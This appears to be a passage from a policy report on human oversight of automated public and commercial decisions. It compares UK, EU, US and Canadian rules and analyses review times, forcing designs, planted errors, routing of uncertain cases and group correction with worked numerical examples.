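The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. The government described the new rules as a "more permissive framework", according to *Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law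 firm Wiggin.

The 2025 Act is clearer than the old law about what counts as human involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, points out that the preamble to the GDPR describes automated decisions as those made "without any human intervention", while official European guidance requires the intervention to be meaningful and more than a token gesture. Read literally, the preamble would let an organisation avoid the rules by having someone click "approve". The Act puts the stricter test into law by defining a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

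*What are the ADM safeguards?* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes "human involvement" in automated decision-making (ADM) from "human intervention". Human involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision. Human intervention is a review by someone able to change the result, which the affected person can request after the decision.

Under these articles, claimants have a right to human review after a decision only if no caseworker was meaningfully involved in making it, though another law may provide an appeal. Claimants whose caseworker approved the software's advice without really considering it are legally entitled to the safeguards, but they may struggle to use them. The organisation may insist that its caseworker was properly involved, and the claimant rarely has evidence of how long the caseworker spent. ICO (2026), in an impact assessment for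 its new draft guidance, cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### High-impact AI in the US federal government

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets the US rules for federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in some circumstances.

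Agencies must test such systems in advance, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who use them. Human oversight must suit the use, and the system should have a fail-safe where practicable. People affected must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The memorandum does not grade decisions by how reversible they are, and it does not generally require a human to make the final decision.

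It replaced a 2024 memorandum that also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of some AI-assisted decisions and have a human decide instead. Of these rules, the opt-out came closest to giving the affected person a right to refuse the software before a decision was made. Its practical value is uncertain, because a person who opts out may wait longer and still faces a binding decision.

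The phrase "principal basis" makes the American rules narrower than Canada's directive. An agency could argue that a summary or score was only one of several things its officer considered, while the Canadian rules cover any summary or score that contributes to the decision. The memorandum also doesn't apply to state courts that use bail scores or private insurers that refuse care.

| Rules | Human role before the decision | What the affected person can get afterwards | Role of reversibility |
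|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A human decides at Levels III and IV | Information about existing ways to challenge the decision | Part of the definition of each level, but few points in the score |
| EU AI Act | Operators of high-risk systems must be able to reject the output | An explanation of some decisions | A criterion for adding high-risk uses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful involvement, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a chance to contest decisions based on a contract or consent | None |
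| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Usually optional, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight suited to the use | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | None |

### A human before the decision or afterwards

A human check before the decision can prevent the harm. It also protects people who would never complain, such as a claimant who doesn't know that a program closed their file.

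A rule that requires human review can't ensure that the reviewer thinks about the case, as Medicare Advantage's nursing-facility denials suggest. Checking every case also delays correct decisions along with wrong ones. And if an organisation can show that a human took part, the affected person may lose the right to an explanation or a review, as under the UK rules.

A review on request concentrates staff time on disputed cases. The person asking also brings information that the first decision lacked, as Samira can by pointing to the police visit. But she has to know what went wrong, have the energy to object, and be able to bear the consequences while she waits.

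An agency with limited staff time can review every decision briefly or fewer decisions at greater length. Suppose its software proposes 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong, and its staff have 1,000 hours for reviews. If they check every refusal in advance, they have six minutes for each and might catch 20% of the mistakes, or 200. If they review only on request, and 1,000 people ask, they have an hour for each and might catch 90% of the mistakes in those cases.

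Reviews on request then correct more mistakes than the advance check only if at least 223 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused ask for one. If they asked at the rate Medicare Advantage patients appealed (11.5%), staff would correct about 104 mistakes, roughly half as many as the advance check, and all of them late. At that rate, reviews on request would correct more only if the six-minute advance check were a formality that caught fewer than about 10% of the mistakes.

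The agency could also divide staff hours by how reversible each refusal is. If 2,000 of the refusals would be hard to undo, for example because they might lead to deportation to a country where the agency could no longer reach the person, staff could spend half an hour on each of those before it took effect. A wrong refusal among the other 8,000 might delay someone by a few weeks. Those people would still need another way to get a review, and the agency would have to find extra hours for it.

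Canada's directive uses reversibility to set one level of oversight for a whole system, which is simpler to administer than setting it for each decision but less precise. The same benefits system may handle a routine change of address and a decision that leaves a family without rent money. If both get the same level of oversight, staff will spend either too much time on the address change or too little on the benefits decision.

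The level of oversight can also depend on whether the decision is an approval or a refusal. Under IRCC's tools and Norway's automatic permits, software can approve applicants, but only officers can refuse them. An applicant who is correctly approved loses nothing from the lack of human review and gets the decision sooner. Mistaken approvals can still harm others, for instance if the applicant is dangerous, so an IRCC officer still checks admissibility.

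When a decision takes something away, the law can also require human review before the decision takes effect. Uber could tell a driver with low ratings that it will close their account in two weeks unless a reviewer finds a mistake. If a driver is suspected of endangering passengers, two weeks may be too long, and Uber would have to suspend the account first and review it quickly. The driver would lose earnings during the review, so a fair rule would also require Uber to compensate them if the suspicion proved wrong.

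## Oversight mechanisms that the studies recommend

A legal requirement for a person to review a driver's account before Uber closes it will achieve little if the reviewer has two minutes and a manager who dislikes delays. Researchers and data protection authorities have recommended oversight safeguards for use before an organisation introduces a system, while an operator is deciding, and after the decision reaches the affected person. Researchers have tested some ways of presenting advice to operators, but the evidence for other safeguards, such as pausing a disputed decision, comes mostly from cases where they were missing.

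### Proving that oversight works before deployment

Green argues that requiring human oversight can help keep a faulty system in use. Officials who doubt a program may accept it because a person will check its output. If that person can't check it reliably, the officials have dropped their objection but the risk is no lower.

Oversight can also shift blame to the operator. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because the chief chose the system and the companies supplied it.

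Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a reoffending score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

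Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify the system in writing, showing that the use should not be banned outright, that the program is reliable, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would also need evidence that the oversight works. Green suggests testing the oversight with members of the public, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the system. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

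Requiring agencies to justify their automated tools can reveal many problems, as it did at the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), which has more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for closer checks. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's annexes to a letter about these tools, reports that for more than half, the selection criteria came from general experience or had no recorded origin. The administration had completed formal data protection impact assessments for fewer than 10% of the tools, and other privacy checks for up to 10%. It had tested very few for bias, and nearly 15% involved no human. In its response, the administration listed missing or unproven human involvement as one of three serious concerns.

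The authority also expects evidence that a tool finds more violations than random checks would. If staff find 60 errors in 1,000 returns selected by the tool and 55 in 1,000 random ones, the small improvement hardly justifies treating some taxpayers differently.

Green's proposal also has weaknesses. An agency can test one oversight arrangement and introduce another, as the Home Office did when specialists checked every asylum summary in the pilot but few after the launch. Approval should therefore cover the staffing as well as the software. A public vote may also give little protection to unpopular groups, such as asylum seekers or people suspected of benefit fraud. Green found no policy that required tests of human oversight before launch, so there was no record of what such a requirement achieves.

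### Whether removing the human would be worse

Green would let a reliable program decide largely alone when a decision follows fixed rules, but would keep people in charge when it needs individual judgement. He does not think agencies should abolish human overrides for every kind of decision, even if most overrides make decisions worse.

The cases support keeping human reviewers where they have information the program lacks, as Allegheny's screeners did. Without such reviewers, Robodebt's errors reached hundreds of thousands of recipients. A poor reviewer can still do more harm than good, so whether to keep one depends on how many errors they catch and how many they introduce.

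### A review desk with two minutes per case

Suppose a benefits agency's software proposes 200 refusals a day and one reviewer checks them all. At two minutes each, the checks take 6 hours 40 minutes, which leaves 50 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day for breaks, phone calls and questions to colleagues. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 200 reviews take 50 hours, and the agency needs about seven and a half times as many reviewers.

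In a hypothetical case, a two-minute review catches two of ten wrong refusals and a 15-minute review catches eight. If a wrong refusal and a wrong payment are equally harmful, the two-minute review is worth keeping only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than two of the 190 correct refusals. If a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong payment, the reviewer could wrongly override up to nine.

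The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, sets no ideal review time because the time needed depends on the decision. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends capping the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during reviews. At 15 minutes per case, the cap for this desk would be about 26 cases a day. The agency would have to hire more people, let the other 174 cases wait, or issue those decisions unchecked. A cap therefore protects claimants only if the software can't issue refusals faster than staff can review them.

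More time also achieves little if reviewers lack the authority to act. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. It recommends that operators have "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt a whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. A reviewer who saw the same mistake in three refusals could then halt the system before it issued the next day's 200 refusals.

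Even reviewers with authority may use it to benefit their employer. EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An agency that rewards staff for refusing claims should expect its reviewers to approve wrong refusals, even if it trains them well.

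Training can still improve operators' competence. EDPS recommends showing operators cases in which the system failed, citing research in which this reduced automation bias. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes a similar method in which trainees work through examples where a model is confidently right, confidently wrong or uncertain. In experiments, trainees became better at deciding when to rely on the model. The task was answering questions about short texts, so the gain may not carry over to benefit claims. Green adds that training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias.

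Reviewers also need information that the algorithm lacks. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an algorithm that treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud, when a person would recognize a misplaced comma. A reviewer may have to contact the applicant to check, which is difficult in a two-minute review.

An explanation of the program's output is a poor substitute for such information. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

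### Judging a case before seeing the output

Some designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, make the operator think before accepting advice. For example, the operator may have to record a decision before seeing the program's, or wait before the advice appears.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs. The analysis covered 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to ask for the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

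| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong, but people without any advice still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants with forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice at once. If that small difference is real, the forcing designs led people to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Using them makes sense for an agency if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

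The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people pause, but doesn't show that recording a judgement first works better than a delay. The participants were also online workers paid about $2.50 to choose food, and their choices did not affect any claimant.

People may dislike the designs that protect them best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the most effective designs often seemed frustrating or cumbersome. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* were less negative. On a five-point scale, they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but were only slightly, and not significantly, less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78). Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was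 wrong. An agency that chooses an interface by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

Barot favours letting operators form their own view before they see a system's advice, and cites a study in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The more expert doctors rated the "AI" advice lower, but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed an opinion, rather than because they deferred to a machine. But people who have already decided may find it hard to change their minds, so they may reject good advice.

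Having reviewers judge each case before they see the software's output uses up much of the time that the software saves. If a benefits agency handles 200 cases a day and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to decide each one unaided, the agency is back to 50 hours of work a day. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a less time-consuming test in which reviewers decide several cases before seeing the algorithm's output, and the organisation compares the results.

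### Second reviewers and planted errors

Under the "four-eyes principle", two people check an important decision. EDPS describes a sequential version, in which a second operator confirms or challenges the first one's decision, and a parallel version, in which neither operator knows the other's decision and so can't be influenced by it.

On the benefits desk, suppose two reviewers each spend two minutes on every case and independently catch 20% of the errors. If either reviewer's objection stops a refusal, they catch 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If both must object, they catch only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and just agrees, the agency pays for two reviews but still catches only 20%. The 36% estimate is also optimistic, because different reviewers often find the same errors hard to see. Letting one objection stop a refusal also produces more mistaken overrides,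 so EDPS recommends a documented procedure for resolving disagreements.

The EDPS recommends independent second reviews for decisions with legal or other serious effects, but gives no figure for how many errors they prevent. An agency would have to test whether two independent two-minute reviews prevent more errors than one four-minute review.

Planted errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority describes a similar method, which it calls "mystery shopping", in which the organisation slips misleading data or outputs into the reviewers' work and checks whether they object.

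Four planted refusals a day would take the benefits reviewer eight minutes. After 20 working days, the agency would have 80 results. If the reviewer caught 20 of the planted refusals, their true detection rate would probably be between about 16% and 34%. This estimate is precise enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything, but not to detect a small decline. Planted errors measure only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, and staff may learn to recognise them. The agency would also have to make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real claimant.

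### Sending uncertain cases to people

A program can also pass difficult cases to a person and handle the rest itself, as German banks do when a loan application gets a yellow result. EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that alerts an operator when someone's declared income conflicts with official records. It warns that a system won't hand over control unless its designers build in a way to do so.

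If the benefits reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of 26 cases, the number of errors caught depends heavily on which cases are chosen. A random 26 would contain about 1.3 of the ten errors, and the reviewer would catch one, compared with two from skimming all 200. To match the skimming, the 26 cases would have to contain a quarter of the errors. If they contained six, the reviewer would catch nearly five, but the four errors in the remaining cases would go out unreviewed.

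The program did not flag those four errors as doubtful. Barot cautions that a model's confidence scores are not always reliable. The agency should therefore also refer cases that show simple signs of trouble, such as a missing document, and some cases chosen at random. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends mixing randomly chosen people into the group that an algorithm has selected for checks. This also stops reviewers from assuming that everyone they see is suspicious.

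### Giving reasons and pausing the decision

Many errors will survive the review, and often only the affected person can spot them. That person needs to know that there was a decision and what it relied on. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch authority's separate draft guidelines on explanations call for people to be able to check whether the data are accurate and lawful, and then challenge the decision. The draft distinguishes general explanations of the process from specific ones. For example, a claimant can spot a mistake more easily in a letter stating that the agency counted a €3,000 severance payment as monthly income than in one stating only that "software assessed your income."

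EDPS recommends clear ways to appeal, feedback forms within the service and anonymous reporting of suspected errors. These make it easier to complain, but Green objects that a right to review after the decision still puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm.

Suspensive effect can prevent some of that harm by pausing a decision while it is being challenged. Suppose an agency demands €1,000 each from 1,000 people, 100 of whom owe nothing. If everyone appeals and each appeal takes three months, the agency receives €900,000 of valid debts three months late. At 4% interest, the delay costs about €9,000. If the agency can no longer collect 5% of the money, it loses another €45,000. Without the pause, the 100 people who owe nothing each go without €1,000 for three months, and some may fall behind on their rent.

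The pause doesn't suit urgent cases, such as when a driver is suspected of endangering passengers. For a refused benefit, the equivalent safeguard would be a provisional payment. But if the claim then fails, the claimant may owe money they can't repay.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority advises the tax administration that selecting someone as a risk must not have significant effects until a human has been meaningfully involved, unless a specific law provides otherwise. This also protects people who would never appeal, if the reviewer has enough time.

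An ordinary check of a tax return does not normally count as a significant effect, but repeated checks can, for instance if a tool keeps selecting chronically ill people because they have high medical costs and low incomes. A reviewer who sees one return at a time may find each check reasonable and miss the pattern, so someone has to look at results over several years.

### Correcting similar cases and paying for losses

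An appeal usually corrects one decision, even when it reveals a fault in many others, as the tribunal cases about Robodebt did. Under group correction, the agency would look for every decision with the same fault and reopen it without waiting for more appeals.

The benefits desk handles 6,000 refusals in 30 working days. Suppose one appeal reveals that the software treats severance pay as monthly income, and a search finds 120 other refusals with the same mistake. If those claimants appealed at the 11.5% rate seen in Medicare Advantage, about 14 would appeal and 106 would stay without the benefit, whereas correcting the refusals as a group would reach all 120.

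To search like this, the agency must have kept the data and the version of the software behind each decision. It also has to waive appeal deadlines for the people it finds. The method works better for errors caused by a faulty rule than for errors that vary from case to case, such as asylum summaries that each leave out a different fact. For a statistical model, the agency could run a corrected version on old cases and have staff review the cases whose results change. Some of those changes would go against the claimant, so they should not take effect automatically.

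The EDPS recommends finding the root cause of a failure and recording the lessons, but its checklist does not include reopening similar decisions. Its 2025 report comes closer to recommending this, quoting the legal scholar Smuha's argument that remedies should allow review of the whole system as well as individual cases.

Compensation covers some of what people lost before the correction and can give the agency a reason to prevent errors. Suppose a reviewer costs €250 a day. Lengthening reviews from two minutes to 15 requires six and a half more reviewers, at €1,625 a day, and catches six more wrong refusals, so each prevented error costs about €270. If the agency had to pay more than that for every wrong refusal, longer reviews would save it money. But if people had to apply for compensation and only one wronged claimant in ten received it, the payment would have to exceed €2,700 to have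 the same effect.

### Why override and appeal rates can mislead

Organisations often monitor oversight by counting overrides, because their software already records them. EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS observes that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether the officers used their own judgement.

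Appeal rates are an imperfect outside check because they depend on whether people understand the decision and can afford to fight it. Two agencies can have the same override rate and nearly the same number of appeals even when one makes far more mistakes. Each of the hypothetical desks below handles 20,000 proposed refusals over 100 days, of which 1,000 are wrong. The example assumes that only people who were wrongly refused appeal.

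| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 1,000 (5%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 200 | 900 |
| Benefits wrongly granted through overrides | 200 | 900 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 50% | 11% |
| Appeals | 100 | 99 |

Desk B makes four and a half times as many mistakes, but a manager who saw only overrides and appeals could not tell the desks apart. Every appeal succeeds at both desks, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them either. Nobody appeals against a benefit granted by mistake, so half of each desk's errors can't appear in the appeal figures.

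A random sample would reveal the difference. Suppose experienced staff decide four sampled cases a day without seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided. At 15 minutes each, this takes an hour a day. After 100 days, they could expect to find about eight wrong outcomes in 400 cases at Desk A and 36 at Desk B. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate, which on this desk would take five hours a day. As EDPS warns in its 2025 report, sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and errors outside the sample go uncorrected unless the agency looks for similar cases.

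### Where the data protection authorities agree and disagree

In the EDPS, Dutch and French documents, oversight depends on working conditions as well as formal powers. None is binding law. The EDPS checklist is for self-assessment, and Barot's paper is a research review, not official compliance guidance. The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), it covers people, technology, design, process and governance, much the same topics as the consultation draft.

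| Question | EDPS | Dutch authority's draft | Barot's review for CNIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the reviewer judge first? | An option when time allows | A way to test reviewers | One of the two preferred arrangements |
| Should there be a second person? | Yes, for decisions with serious effects | Possibly, as part of a team with different skills | A third party could settle disagreements between a person and an AI |
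| Can software choose which cases people see? | It should hand over cases it can't handle reliably | Add random cases to those it selects | Not enough under EU law without further human involvement |
| What does the override rate show? | One of several performance indicators | A starting point for investigation | Not a focus of the review |

The studies disagree most clearly about routing, which determines whether a person or the system handles each case. EDPS wants systems to pass uncertain cases to people. Barot concludes that letting an algorithm do the routing does not meet the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act unless the organisation adds several layers of human involvement. This overstates the requirements of the GDPR, which allows fully automated decisions under its exceptions. But it identifies a real gap, because claimants whose cases the software decides get no human review,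 even if the agency advertises a human reviewer. Routing is easier to defend where the software can only approve applications, as in Norway's immigration system.

EDPS worries about operators who almost always agree with a system, but it also says in its checklist that a system needing frequent intervention should not go into use until its designers have dealt with the risks. These concerns are compatible if the agency separates how often the system is wrong from how often staff override it. Staff should rarely need to override a system that makes few errors, but one that makes many needs repair even if nobody overrides it.

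The EDPS recommends measuring reviewers' accuracy and speed with planted test cases. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also supports such tests, but warns that monitoring can discourage staff from questioning an algorithm. In Poland, a trainer told job-centre clerks not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. An agency could reduce this fear by reporting results for the whole team, using individual results only for training, and examining wrong approvals as closely as overrides.
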